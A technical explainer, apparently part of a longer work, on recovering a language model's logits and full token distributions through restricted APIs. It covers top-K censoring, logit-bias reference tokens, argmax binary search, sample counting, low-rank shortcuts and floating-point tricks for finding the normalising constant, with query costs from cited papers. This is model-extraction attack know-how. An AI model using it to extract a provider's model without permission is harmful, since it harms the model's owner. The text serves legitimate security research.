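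Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, call the collection of all these distributions the identified set, a term from econometrics. They measure its size by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no tokens. They prove that the greatest distance between any two distributions in the set is

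U_K = (v − K) × exp(τ) / (Z + (v − K) × exp(τ))

Here v − K is the number of hidden tokens, τ is the lowest visible logit, and Z is the sum of the exponentials of the visible logits. In the example, Z is e² + e, or 10.11, and the three hidden tokens can add at most 3e, or 8.15, to that sum. U_K is therefore 8.15/18.26, or about 0.45, which is the distance between the two extreme cases above.

The visible logits fix the ratios between the visible tokens' probabilities, so two candidate distributions can differ only in the total probability of the hidden tokens and in how that probability is divided among them. Suppose the hidden totals are t and s. The visible probabilities then differ by a total of |t − s|, and the hidden ones by at most t + s. Half the combined difference is therefore at most the larger of t and s, and neither can exceed U_K, the hidden total when every hidden logit equals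 τ.

Adding the same constant to every score multiplies exp(τ) and Z by the same factor, so U_K doesn't change. Anyone who knows the vocabulary size can therefore compute U_K from the visible scores in a single response, even if the constant is unknown.

### Why the normaliser matters

A short list of log-probabilities is more useful for reconstructing probabilities than a list of raw logits for the same tokens. Suppose the hidden logits in the example are 0, −1 and −2. An interface that returned log-probabilities would list −0.452 and −1.452, which correspond to probabilities of 0.636 and 0.234. These probabilities add up to 0.870, so the hidden tokens share the remaining 0.130.

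The only remaining unknown is how that 0.130 is divided among the hidden tokens. Two candidate distributions differ most when each assigns all of it to a different hidden token, so the greatest distance between candidates falls from 0.45 to 0.13. Both kinds of list give the difference of 1 between the top two logits, but only the log-probabilities reflect the normaliser, which depends on the hidden tokens.

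Nie and colleagues measured the difference on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, after training it further on grade-school mathematics problems. Over 3,200 positions, the mean U_K was 0.908 for a list of 20 scores without the normaliser. With log-probabilities, the ambiguity equals the hidden probability, which averaged 0.176. Longer lists reduced U_K only slowly:

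| Tokens listed | Mean U_K |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.984 |
| 10 | 0.970 |
| 20 | 0.908 |
| 50 | 0.858 |
| 100 | 0.809 |

U_K stays high because it allows for every hidden token being as likely as the last one listed. Even if the exponential of the 20th logit is only a ten-thousandth of Z, the 151,916 hidden tokens could together have about 15 times the probability of the whole list. Most hidden tokens in a real model are far less likely than the last listed token, so U_K describes the worst case rather than the amount of probability that is typically missing.

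Anyone who needs a single estimate must choose how much probability to give the hidden tokens. In the five-token example, giving them 0.177 yields a KL divergence of 0.194 from both extreme cases, and any other choice increases the divergence from one of them. No method can therefore guarantee a smaller error from that response alone. For the Qwen3 model with 20 unnormalised scores, the corresponding minimum was 0.538. The true worst case may be higher, because the calculation considers only the two extremes.

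Knowing more about the model can shrink the set. If it is a fine-tuned version of a public model, the reader might assume that fine-tuning raised no hidden token's logit by more than a fixed amount. With a limit of 1, the mean ambiguity for 20 scores fell from 0.908 to 0.492, and with a limit of 5 it fell to 0.752. But the actual increases often exceeded these limits. The largest increase at each position had a median of 4.25, and it was above 5 at 21% of positions. Using this assumption also requires comparing raw logits from two models, so the reader must first remove any common shift between them.

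Nie and colleagues also trained copies of the base model to match the listed scores. The copies' average KL divergence from the hidden model fell from 3.15 with one listed token to 0.69 with 100. A training method that also used the order of the tokens and the ceiling on hidden logits reached 0.36 with only 10 tokens, but it did no better with 100 (0.40). Training can draw on patterns across many positions, whereas U_K treats each position separately. (A copy with similar probabilities doesn't necessarily have similar abilities.)

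### Cancelling the normaliser with a reference token

A logit bias can bring a hidden token into the list of log-probabilities that an interface returns. Suppose an interface to the soup model returns only the two highest log-probabilities, and a user wants the one for "cold", which ranks third. Adding 5 to its logit changes the logits from (5, 3, 1) to (5, 3, 6), which puts "cold" at the top. But the bias also raises the normaliser, from 5.143 to 6.349. The interface therefore reports a log-probability of −0.349 for "cold", and subtracting the bias gives −5.349 instead of the true value, −4.143.

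Comparing "cold" with a token that has no bias solves this. "Hot" is still on the list, now with a log-probability of −1.349, and the new normaliser affects both tokens equally. Write B for the bias, N′ for the new normaliser, and y for a reported log-probability. For the raised token i and the reference token r,

yᵢ = zᵢ + B − N′

yᵣ = zᵣ − N′

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes N′:

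zᵢ − zᵣ = yᵢ − yᵣ − B

In the example, −0.349 + 1.349 − 5 is −4, the true difference between the logits of "cold" and "hot". (The formula in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* has the wrong sign for B.)

Repeating this for the rest of the vocabulary gives every logit up to a shared additive constant, which remains unknown. Applying softmax to these relative logits gives the original probabilities.

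The reference token takes up one of the K places on each list, so each query measures K − 1 new tokens. With K = 5 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, recovering one complete distribution takes 25,000 queries. Any known bias works if it is large enough to bring each token onto the list.

In 2024 Finlayson and colleagues also found that OpenAI's interface could return different numbers for the same query. They suggested that several copies of the model might be running on different hardware. If so, each logit difference is correct for the copy that produced it, but combining differences from several copies gives a distribution that may not match any of them.

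They left a second token without a bias. The difference between the two unbiased tokens' log-probabilities doesn't depend on the bias, so it identifies which version of the output each response came from. Including both tokens in each response leaves K − 2 places for new ones. With four versions, the expected number of queries for the same vocabulary rises to about 133,000.

### Why the faster formula is unstable

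In principle, we can do without the reference token by using the fact that the original probabilities sum to 1. Suppose a user raises K tokens by B, and their reported probabilities, p′, add up to S. The original probability of each is then

pᵢ = p′ᵢ / (exp(B) × (1 − S) + S)

With one listed token and a bias of 5, the interface returns a probability of 0.705 for "cold". The formula gives 0.705/(148.4 × 0.295 + 0.705) ≈ 0.016, which is correct. Each query now measures K tokens instead of K − 1.

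A large bias makes the formula sensitive to rounding. The raised tokens get nearly all the probability, so S is almost 1, and the formula multiplies the tiny value 1 − S by a huge number. With a bias of 20, "cold" has a logit of 21 and the normaliser is about 21.00000013. Software that uses 32-bit numbers rounds the normaliser to 21 and reports a log-probability of 0. S is then exactly 1, and the formula gives "cold" an original probability of 1 instead of 0.016.

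The reference method still works with the same rounded numbers. "Hot" has a log-probability of 5 − 21, or −16, so the difference is 0 + 16 − 20, which is again −4.

A smaller bias preserves more of the remainder but may not bring the token onto the list. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* describes two compromises by other researchers. One starts with a small bias and increases it for tokens that haven't yet appeared. The other chooses each token's bias using an existing estimate of its logit.

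A user can learn about hidden tokens even if the interface lists only the top token's log-probability and allows only a bias of −1. Lowering "cold" by 1 slightly reduces the normaliser, so the log-probability of "hot" rises from −0.1429 to −0.1328. The size of the rise depends only on the original probability of "cold":

p = (1 − exp(y − y′)) / (1 − 1/e)

Here y and y′ are the top token's log-probabilities before and after the change. The result is again 0.016. But for a token with a probability of one in a million, the rise would be only about 0.0000006, which rounding can easily hide.

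### Measuring gaps from text alone

At a temperature of zero, the interface always returns the token with the highest logit. If a user adds a bias to another token, the interface returns that token instead once the bias exceeds the gap between the two logits. The user can therefore measure the gap by finding the smallest bias that changes the output.

In the soup example, "cold" trails "hot" by 4. Suppose we know only that the gap is between 0 and 10. With a bias of 5 on "cold", the model returns "cold", so the gap is at most 5. With 2.5 and then 3.75 it returns "hot", and with 4.375 it returns "cold". These four single-token responses show that the gap is between 3.75 and 4.375.

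This method doesn't need the normaliser, because only the order of the scores determines which token wins. Each query halves the remaining range, so measuring a gap of up to B to within ε takes about log₂(B/ε) queries. For a gap of up to 100 and an accuracy of 0.01, that is 14 queries. If the largest permitted bias doesn't make a token win, the user learns only that the gap is larger than that bias.

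Finlayson and colleagues credit the method to a 2023 paper by John Morris and colleagues. Finlayson's group estimates that measuring 100,000 tokens to within a millionth, with biases of up to 100, would take 800,000 queries. That figure corresponds to a base-10 logarithm, but each query halves the range, so the logarithm should be base 2, which gives about 2.7 million queries.

Testing one token at a time is inefficient because each response has only two possible outcomes. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* describes a better method that biases many tokens in the same query. If the model returns "salty", its logit plus its bias is at least as high as the same sum for every other token, so one response gives an inequality for each of the other tokens. Inequalities from different queries can also be combined. If the logit for "hot" is at most 2 above the logit for "salty", and the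 logit for "salty" is at most 3 above the logit for "cold", then the logit for "hot" is at most 5 above the logit for "cold".

A query reveals little if its biases make one token almost certain to be returned. The most efficient version uses the earlier responses to set the biases so that all the tokens have a roughly equal chance.

Information theory limits how far such improvements can go. If a query returns one of 300 tokens, the result carries at most log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits. If logits are spread evenly over a range of 100, measuring one to 18 binary places takes about 24.6 bits, which requires at least 3.0 queries on average. The best method in the paper needed 3.7. Real logits aren't spread evenly, so a method that used their typical distribution might need fewer.

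### Precision and query costs

The same 2024 paper compared the recovered logits with the true ones by counting the bits on which they agreed. Each extra bit of agreement roughly halves the error.

| The interface returns | Method | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five log-probabilities | Reference token and four others | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Five log-probabilities | Five new tokens, no reference | 11.5 | 0.64 |
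| One log-probability | Bias of −1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| Text only | Halving, one token at a time | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Text only | Many tokens at once | 15.7 | 5.4 |
| Text only | Many tokens at once, with equal chances | 18.0 | 3.7 |

The method without a reference should have needed only 0.2 queries per logit, but because it was unstable, it had to repeat queries with different biases. It ended up slower and less accurate than the simpler method.

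Withholding the log-probabilities increased the number of queries needed per logit about fifteenfold, from 0.25 to 3.7, but the logits could still be recovered with 18 bits of precision. OpenAI and Google have restricted the settings that made these results possible, so they are now mainly of historical interest for the services involved.

### Counting repeated samples

If an interface offers neither scores nor a bias, a user can still sample the next token many times at a temperature above zero and count the results. The share of samples in which a token appears estimates its probability, p.

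With n independent samples, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). As with rounding errors, dividing by p gives the error in log p:

standard error of log p ≈ √((1 − p)/(np))

For an unlikely token, the error in a log-probability estimated from samples is about one divided by the square root of the token's expected count. A token with a probability of 0.001 appears about 10 times in 10,000 samples, so the error in its log-probability is about 0.32, and the estimated probability is typically off by about a third. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes about 100,000 samples, and 0.01 takes about 10 million.

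For the soup example, 1,000 samples would give:

| Token | Probability | Expected count | Standard error of log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.867 | 867 | 0.012 |
| salty | 0.117 | 117 | 0.087 |
| cold | 0.016 | 16 | 0.25 |

To find the standard error of a relative logit, we add the reciprocals of the two expected counts and take the square root. This gives 0.10 for the gap between "hot" and "salty" and 0.25 for the gap between "hot" and "cold". In both cases, the rarer token causes most of the uncertainty.

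A token that never appears in the samples has no finite logit estimate. With 1,000 samples, a token whose probability is 0.001 has a 37% chance of never appearing. A token's absence from n samples gives only an upper limit on its probability, about 3/n at 95% confidence.

If the interface permits a large enough logit bias, measuring a one-in-a-million token takes little more work than measuring a common one. Without a bias, the probability must be estimated by counting samples, and the rare token appears only about ten times in ten million. Counting therefore can't practically recover centred logits for a large vocabulary, because they depend heavily on rare tokens.

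Raising the temperature makes rare tokens appear more often, but the user must then multiply the estimated gaps by T, which also multiplies their errors. In the soup example with 1,000 samples, the error in the gap between "hot" and "cold" falls from 0.25 at T = 1 to 0.22 at T = 2, but rises to 0.34 at T = 4.

### How many samples are enough

Some applications need fairly accurate probabilities. Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, test whether a given model wrote a text. They compare the text's average log-probability under the model with the average expected for the model's own writing. For models whose interfaces don't return log-probabilities, such as Anthropic's Claude, they propose estimating the distribution at each position by sampling. With 1,000 samples per position, or 150,000 for a 150-token text, the test worked nearly as well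 as with exact probabilities in most settings, though some settings might need more.

Much rougher estimates can be enough when a test combines many positions. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether one model derives from another. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they saw late in training, so if a suspect model's probabilities rise with the order in which the original model saw its training texts, that is evidence of a shared origin.

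This test needs only the ranking of the probabilities. To see how well it works with text alone, the researchers took 3 million passages from the training data of OLMo-7B, an open model. They gave the model the first 16 tokens of each passage, sampled the next token 1, 4 or 16 times, and counted how often the sample matched the original token. The rank correlation between these estimates and the true log-probabilities was 0.71 with one sample, 0.85 with four and 0.92 with 16.

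A single sample gives an estimate of either 0 or 1, which is too coarse to be very informative about any one passage. Across 3 million passages, one sample per passage still gave a p-value of 0.00016, strong evidence of a connection. Four samples lowered the p-value to 0.0000006, but 16 samples gave 0.000006, so better estimates didn't always give stronger evidence.

*Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) also uses sampling, to judge whether a text was in a model's training data. It estimates the probabilities of whole words because an outsider may not know how a commercial model divides text into tokens. Most experiments used 100 samples per context, but the benchmark that included paid models used only 10. In one experiment, performance stopped improving after about 70 samples.

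With so few samples, the right word often never appears. To avoid estimates of zero, Niu and colleagues let each sampled word also count partly towards words with similar meanings. Their full method compares a text's likelihood after passages known to be in the training data with its likelihood after other passages. In tests on Pythia-6.9B, partial counting raised this method's average AUROC from 79.0% to 85.3%. Without those passages, exact counting did slightly better, at 61.0% against 58.7%.

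The smoothed numbers are useful scores, but we can't recover relative logits from them. Suppose every sampled word is "hot", and the similarity between "hot" and "warm" is 0.8. At a setting close to the one that worked best, the method would give "hot" a probability of 1 and "warm" 0.37, even though "warm" was never sampled.

### Measuring fewer tokens

The methods above treat the logits as separate unknowns, but the output matrix makes them depend on one another. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens may compute all its logits from a hidden state of only 4,096 numbers. Once we know these dependencies, we can calculate the rest of the logits from a few thousand measured ones.

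For example, in the output matrix of the soup model with a two-number hidden state, the rows for "hot" and "salty" differ from the row for "cold" by (2, 0) and (1, 0). The logit gap between "hot" and "cold" is therefore twice the gap between "salty" and "cold" for every prompt.

We can discover this relationship without seeing the matrix. In the "too" prompt, the complete output gives gaps of 4 and 2. If we measure a gap of −2 between "hot" and "cold" in the "fridge" prompt, the gap between "salty" and "cold" must be −1, although we never measured "salty" in that prompt. Softmax turns these gaps into probabilities of 0.090 for "hot", 0.245 for "salty" and 0.665 for "cold".

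Finlayson and colleagues extend this to a hidden state with d numbers:

1. Recover complete distributions for d different prompts, none of which is a combination of the others when written as log-ratios to a reference token.
2. For a new prompt, measure d log-ratios.
3. Solve d linear equations to find the weighted sum of the original distributions' log-ratios that matches these measurements.
4. Use the same weights to calculate all the remaining log-ratios.

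The second step involves d + 1 tokens, including the reference. (Finlayson and colleagues count only d.) For a vocabulary of 100,000 and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the number of queries per new distribution falls as follows:

| Access | Measuring every token | Using the low rank |
|---|---|---|
| Five log-probabilities and a bias | 25,000 | About 1,020 |
| Text only and a bias, at 3.7 queries per logit | 370,000 | About 15,200 |

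The saving depends on the ratio of vocabulary size to hidden size. It is about a hundredfold for Pythia-70M but only about sixteenfold for Llama 3 70B.

The first step is expensive. With five log-probabilities per response, recovering 4,096 complete distributions takes about 102 million queries. The shortcut pays off only for someone who needs many more distributions than that, or who can reuse the results of another person's work. If the output matrix is public, as it would be for a fine-tuned open model whose last layer hasn't changed, the matrix itself provides the relationships and no such preparation is necessary. (The collected distributions also reveal the hidden size and much of the output matrix.)

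The calculation can magnify errors. In the soup model, an error of 0.1 in the gap between "salty" and "cold" becomes an error of 0.2 in the gap between "hot" and "cold". Larger systems of equations can magnify errors much more, so it helps to measure extra tokens and find the weights that best fit them all. Estimates from counting are poorly suited to this calculation, because few positions have thousands of tokens likely enough to count accurately.

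The relationships hold only while the output matrix stays the same and the logits remain a linear function of h. Updating the matrix requires new distributions, and soft-capping makes the logits nonlinear in h.

Low-rank structure isn't enough to recover the full distribution from an ordinary top-K output either. A list of 20 tokens gives 19 gaps, far fewer than the 4,096 needed to determine the weights. The low-rank constraint can still reduce the ambiguity that Nie and colleagues measured, because their identified set includes many distributions that the model's output matrix could never produce.

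## Finding the missing constant

Recovering every relative logit at a position still leaves one number unknown, the constant that softmax removed. One true logit would supply it, and so would the normaliser, N, which can be added to every log-probability to give the logits. The probabilities alone don't determine either value. But a model computes its logits with a particular output matrix, its software stores them in a particular number format, and adding a logit bias rounds them in a way that depends on their size. Each of these facts can rule out some of the logit vectors that fit the probabilities, and sometimes only one remains.

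### Guessing the average logit

The crudest method is to assume that the logits average zero. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020), a paper on copying image classifiers through their outputs, used this method for classifiers that returned only probabilities. It subtracted the mean log-probability from each log-probability and treated the results as the original logits. This worked well because the true logits of the pre-trained classifiers it examined averaged close to zero.

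For the soup model, the same guess that the logits average zero gives (2, 0, −2) instead of (5, 3, 1), so every logit is 3 too low. There is little reason to expect a language model's logits to average zero, because ordinary training with Adam moves the average row of the output matrix away from zero. But if the developer kept the matrix centred during training, as Stollenwerk and colleagues did with some of their models, the centred logits are the actual logits.

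If the developer used a z-loss instead, the log-probabilities are a better guess at the logits. The z-loss pulls the log-normaliser towards zero, but usually not exactly to zero, so the guess will still be somewhat wrong, by an amount that varies between positions.

### When a known output matrix is enough

Someone who knows the output matrix W may be able to calculate the constant exactly instead of guessing it. This matters when they can't run the whole model. For example, a company might fine-tune an open model without changing its last layer, keep the other weights private and return log-probabilities to its users.

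The column space of W is the set of all logit vectors Wh as h varies. If h can be any vector, the complete probabilities uniquely determine the logits if and only if the all-ones vector **1** = (1, 1, …, 1) is not in the column space of W.

To prove the "if" part, suppose that **1** is not in the column space and that two hidden states, h and h′, give the same probabilities. Their logits can differ only by a common shift, so

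W(h′ − h) = c**1**

for some number c. If c were not zero, W would turn (h′ − h)/c into **1**, which would put **1** in the column space after all. So c is zero, and the two logit vectors are the same.

For the "only if" part, suppose **1** is in the column space, so Wa = **1** for some vector a. Then the hidden state h + ca gives the logits Wh + c**1** for any scalar c. Softmax maps all these logit vectors to the same probabilities, and W could have produced any of them.

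The soup model from the earlier sections fails this test, but changing one row of its matrix is enough to pass it:

| Token | Row of W | Row of a new matrix, M |
|---|---|---|
| hot | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| salty | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| cold | (0, 1) | (1, −1) |

Both matrices turn the hidden state (2, 1) into the logits (5, 3, 1). A reader who sees only the probabilities can calculate that the logit for "hot" is 2 higher than the logit for "salty", which is 2 higher than the logit for "cold", but doesn't know the hidden state, (h₁, h₂).

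In M, the row for "hot" minus the row for "salty" is (1, 0), so h₁ equals the first gap, which is 2. The row for "salty" minus the row for "cold" is (0, 2), so 2h₂ equals the second gap, which is also 2, and h₂ is 1. Multiplying M by (2, 1) gives the logits, (5, 3, 1).

With W, both row differences are (1, 0), so each gap equals h₁, which is 2, and neither depends on h₂. The second column of W is all ones, so raising h₂ by 10 raises every logit by 10. The hidden states (2, 1) and (2, 11) give the logits (5, 3, 1) and (15, 13, 11). Both sets of logits produce the same probabilities, so the reader can't tell which is right.

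The same calculation works for a full-sized model. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* proves that the log-ratios between tokens are a linear function of the hidden state h, which someone who knows W can reverse. Recovering a hidden state of d numbers requires d independent log-ratios, and so at least d + 1 tokens. For Llama 3 70B, that would be at least 8,193 of the 128,256 log-probabilities.

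Geometry also explains this. *Sigsoftmax* (2018), a paper on the limits of softmax, proves that if the logits fill a d-dimensional space, the log-probabilities fit into a space of d + 1 dimensions. The extra dimension is the all-ones direction, along which the normaliser moves the logits. For M, the logits lie on a plane, and subtracting N moves them off it. The distance the log-probabilities must slide back along the all-ones direction to meet the plane gives N. For W, the all-ones direction lies within the plane, so the log-probabilities never leave it and this method can't find N.

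### How a known matrix can still mislead

The column space of a large trained output matrix is unlikely to contain the all-ones vector exactly, but it can come close. According to Stollenwerk and colleagues, the rows of output matrices tend to scatter fairly evenly around an average that is some distance from zero. A hidden state pointing along this average row gives every token a similar logit, which is nearly the same as adding one constant to all the logits.

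In such a case, small errors in the log-probabilities cause large errors in the constant. Suppose the row for "cold" is (0, 0.99). The hidden state (2, 1) then gives "cold" a logit of 0.99, which is 2.01 below the logit for "salty". The difference between their rows is (1, 0.01), so h₂ contributes only 0.01 of that gap. If a rounding error changes the gap to 2.011, the calculated h₂ rises from 1 to 1.1 and every logit comes out about 0.1 too high. With a real model, fitting h to many more than d + 1 tokens helps reduce this error.

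The matrix must also be the model's own. Adding the same vector to every row leaves all predictions unchanged, so, as Kadav and colleagues note, this shared part can't be identified from probabilities. A matrix reconstructed from a model's probabilities may therefore have the wrong shared part. For example, adding (−3, 1) to every row of M gives the rows (−1, 2), (−2, 2) and (−2, 0). The differences between rows stay the same, so the calculation still finds a hidden state of (2, 1). But it gives the wrong logits, (0, −2, −4), even though they fit the probabilities perfectly.

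Some models add to each token's logit its own fixed number, so that z = Wh + b. This output bias, b, is part of the model, unlike the logit bias that a user sets. If the reader knows b, the condition on W stays the same, because b cancels when we subtract one logit vector from another. With the matrix M and an output bias of (1, 2, 0), the logits are (6, 5, 1), with gaps of 1 and 4. The output bias contributes −1 and 2 to those gaps, and subtracting it leaves gaps of 2 and 2, which again give a hidden state of (2, 1).

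If the output bias b is unknown, even a matrix that passes the test doesn't determine the logits, because adding 10 to every entry of b raises every logit by 10 without changing the probabilities.

### What normalisation adds

The "only if" part of the proof allowed h to be any vector, but most models normalise the final hidden state. Finlayson and colleagues explain that RMS normalisation, the most common method, gives this state a fixed length before any learned scaling. A matrix that fails the test may therefore still leave very few possible values for the constant.

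Both hidden states in the original soup example, (2, 1) and (−1, 2), have length √5. Suppose the model always rescales its hidden states to this length and uses the original matrix W. From the probabilities for the "too" prompt, h₁ is 2, so h₂ must be 1 or −1 to give this length. The logits are then either (5, 3, 1) or (3, 1, −1). In higher dimensions, there are also at most two candidates if W has no redundant columns, because the hidden states that fit the probabilities form a line, and a line meets the sphere of hidden states with the required length in at most two points.

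Real normalisation layers add a tiny number to avoid dividing by zero, so the length varies slightly. In the two models that Finlayson and colleagues measured, it stayed close to its maximum, especially in the larger one.

### Clues from the number format

Computers store logits as floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. This limited precision can reveal something about the constant, even to a reader who knows nothing about the output matrix. The gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers doubles at each power of two. In BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI, the numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 1/256 apart, and those between 2 and 4 are 1/64 apart.

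Software often computes log-probabilities in FP32, a 32-bit format more precise than BF16. If the logits are BF16 numbers, subtracting an FP32 normaliser moves them off the BF16 grid, the set of values BF16 can represent. Adding the right normaliser back returns them all to the grid. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2026) uses this to identify the format of a model's logits.

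The table shows five log-probabilities from one of their examples. The normaliser is 3.1374, to four decimals:

| Token | Log-probability | After adding 3.1374 |
|---|---|---|
| line break | −1.0124 | 2.125 |
| "I" | −2.3718 | 0.765625 |
| space | −2.8288 | 0.30859375 |
| "You" | −3.7936 | −0.65625 |
| "It" | −4.0593 | −0.921875 |

All five results are BF16 numbers. For example, 2.125 is 136/64.

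The first logit is a BF16 number, which has only 16 bits, so it can take at most 2¹⁶, or 65,536, values. Subtracting the first log-probability from each of these values gives the candidates for the normaliser. The search keeps only the candidates that also give BF16 numbers when added to the other log-probabilities. This takes milliseconds, whereas testing all of the about 4.3 billion possible FP32 normalisers would take hours. The search has to allow for small rounding errors, since adding the full-precision normaliser to the last log-probability gives −0.9218752 instead of −0.921875.

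### Why several constants can fit

Identifying the format is easier than identifying the constant. In the five-token example, increasing the normaliser by 1/64 also gives logits that are all BF16 numbers: 2.140625, 0.78125, 0.32421875, −0.640625 and −0.90625. The next 43 steps of 1/64 work too. The 45th step fails because it raises the third logit to 1.01171875. Between 1 and 2, BF16 numbers are 1/128 apart, and this value falls halfway between two of them.

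A longer list of tokens helps most when some of the logits are near zero, where the grid is finest. A shift usually moves these logits to a coarser part of the grid, where they no longer land on grid points. But if the 20 listed logits are all between 16 and 32, the grid spacing is a constant 1/8. Any shift by a multiple of 1/8 that keeps them in this range also puts them on grid points, so we can't tell from the list which shift is right.

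Two constants can even suggest different formats. Zhang and colleagues converted the logits of a small open model, GPT-Neo-125M, to several formats and tested whether the search could identify each one. In 11% of cases it mistook an 8-bit format called E4M3 for a coarser one, E5M2. One collision looked like this:

| | Normaliser | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| True values, in E4M3 | 2.938695 | 1.625, 0.625, 0.625, −0.75, −1.0 |
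| Alternative, in E5M2 | 4.313695 | 3.0, 2.0, 2.0, 0.625, 0.375 |

The search tries the coarsest format first, so it stopped at the second row, where the constant is 1.375 too high. Both rows have the same five log-probabilities, so further analysis of them couldn't tell the rows apart. More responses usually identify the format, because some logits eventually take values that E5M2 can't represent. But each position has its own constant, so more responses don't determine the constant for the original one.

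### What the search found in commercial models

Zhang and colleagues also tested models from OpenAI and Google, using 100 prompts and 20 log-probabilities per prompt:

| Format found | Models | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 100% |
| BF16 | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | 100% |
| BF16 | GPT-4.1 nano | 98% |
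| BF16 | GPT-4o | 97% |

The researchers attribute the few exceptions to collisions at large logits. For GPT-4o, 3% of the prompts pointed to E4M3. BF16 logits between 16 and 32 are multiples of 1/8, so shifting them to between −2 and 2 turns them into valid E4M3 numbers. This can happen whenever the 20 logits span less than 4.

The BF16 results are stronger evidence than the FP32 results. For a BF16 result, the search must find a constant that places 20 numbers on a coarse grid, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The search returns FP32 when no coarser grid fits. If a server stored logits in BF16 but then divided them by a temperature or subtracted a penalty in 32-bit arithmetic, the grid would disappear and the search would return FP32. An FP32 result also gives no information about the constant.

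The search detects only the format of the numbers that enter softmax. Different layers can use different formats, so neither result shows how the developer stored the rest of the model.

### Rounding when a bias is added

The format search needs log-probabilities, but Chen and Gong (2026) show in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that generated tokens alone can reveal the constant. Their method needs an interface that lets the user set a logit bias and always returns the token with the highest score.

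In exact arithmetic, a user could never find the constant through such an interface. Raising every logit by 10 also raises every biased score by 10, so the same token has the highest score whatever biases the user chooses. But computers round the sum of a logit and a bias, and the rounding depends on the size of the sum. Neighbouring FP32 numbers are about 0.0000019 apart just below 32 and about 0.0000038 apart just above it.

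Chen and Gong's example compares the logits (30, 28) with (29.875, 27.875). The second pair is the first with 0.125 subtracted from both logits, so the probabilities are identical. The user adds 2 to the first token's logit and about 4.00000143 to the second token's (exactly 4 + 3 × 2⁻²¹):

| | Logits (30, 28) | Logits (29.875, 27.875) |
|---|---|---|
| First token's score | 32 | 31.875 |
| Second token's score before rounding | 32.00000143 | 31.87500143 |
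| Second token's score after rounding | 32 | 31.87500191 |
| Token returned | First, if it wins ties | Second |

Without rounding, the second token would score higher both times, by the same margin. Above 32, that margin is less than half the gap between neighbouring representable numbers, so rounding produces a tie. Below 32, it is three quarters of the gap, so the second token's score rounds up and stays higher.

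The change happens at a fixed value, 32, so a user who finds how much they must add to a logit to reach 32 can subtract that amount from 32 to get the logit. Chen and Gong prove that, when the method's assumptions hold, 52 single-token responses are enough to find both logits in a pair exactly, if both are positive. A user who knows all the relative logits needs only one true logit to calculate the rest.

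### What the method assumes

The proof depends on several facts about the server:

- The logits are exactly the same each time the user repeats the prompt.
- The server converts each bias to FP32 separately, adds it to the logit in one step and rounds the result correctly.
- It always returns the token with the highest score, and breaks ties in a fixed order (which the user needn't know).
- The user knows a range that contains the logits, and the permitted biases are large enough to move them past a suitable power of two.

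If the server divides the logits by a temperature before adding the bias, the method recovers the divided logits. If the server subtracts the largest logit before adding the bias, the method cannot recover the constant.

The precision of the biases also matters. BF16 logits don't prevent recovery if the server adds the biases in FP32. In tests on four models, knowing that the logits were in BF16 cut the main part of the search from 46–50 queries to 11–15. But if the biases can only be BF16 numbers, the user can't distinguish logits of (30, 28) from (29.875, 27.875) with any choice of biases on the two tokens, because they can't specify a small enough margin.

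Even the first assumption is less safe than it seems. Servers often process several requests together, and the number of requests in a batch can slightly change the order of the arithmetic. In Chen and Gong's tests on two small Pythia models, changing the batch size moved logits by up to five of the smallest possible steps. The method still recovered the right logits for all 16 prompts at batch sizes of one and four. But for 15 of the prompts, the right logits differed between the two batch sizes, so a recovered logit is exact only for the way the model was run.

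Random errors in the responses are easier to handle. In simulations where 10% of the responses were wrong, asking each question once recovered only 17 of 2,520 cases. Repeating each question until the evidence was strong enough recovered 2,502 and took an average of about 243 responses per case.

### Results on three serving systems

Chen and Gong tested the method on their own computers, using three widely used programs for running language models, vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. They limited the biases to 100. In the simpler version, they assumed that both logits were between 16 and 32. In the improved version, they also searched between 8 and 16, checked whether each answer agreed with all the responses, and tried other pairs of tokens if they didn't find exactly one consistent answer.

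The results for Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, were:

| Program | Simple version, exact recoveries | Improved version, exact recoveries | Average requests, improved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | 37 of 64 | 128 of 128 | 119.6 |
| SGLang | 36 of 64 | 128 of 128 | 120.4 |
| llama.cpp | 36 of 64 | 128 of 128 | 115.4 |

The researchers developed the improved version on half of the 128 prompts and tested it on the other half. It made no errors on either.

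Whenever the simple version failed, it returned a wrong answer instead of reporting that it had found none. All the failures involved logits outside the assumed range. Wrong answers of this kind often have the right gap between the two logits, but both logits are shifted towards the edge of the range. On llama.cpp, seven of these wrong answers passed the consistency checks when the method searched only one range. Responses from the second range showed that they were wrong.

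A broader test covered 11 open models with 64 prompts each, for a total of 704 cases. The simple version recovered the exact answer in all 504 cases where the logits were in the assumed range. In the other 200, it gave a wrong answer 103 times and no answer 97 times. A search over 34 ranges, using other token pairs where needed, recovered the answer in 632 of the 704 cases and gave no wrong answers.

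Most of the remaining cases needed larger biases. For eight prompts on BLOOM-560M, the smaller logit was 107 to 143 below 512, the power of two that the method needed to reach, but the bias limit was 100. With a limit of 160, the method recovered all eight. Pythia-160M needed a limit of 256.

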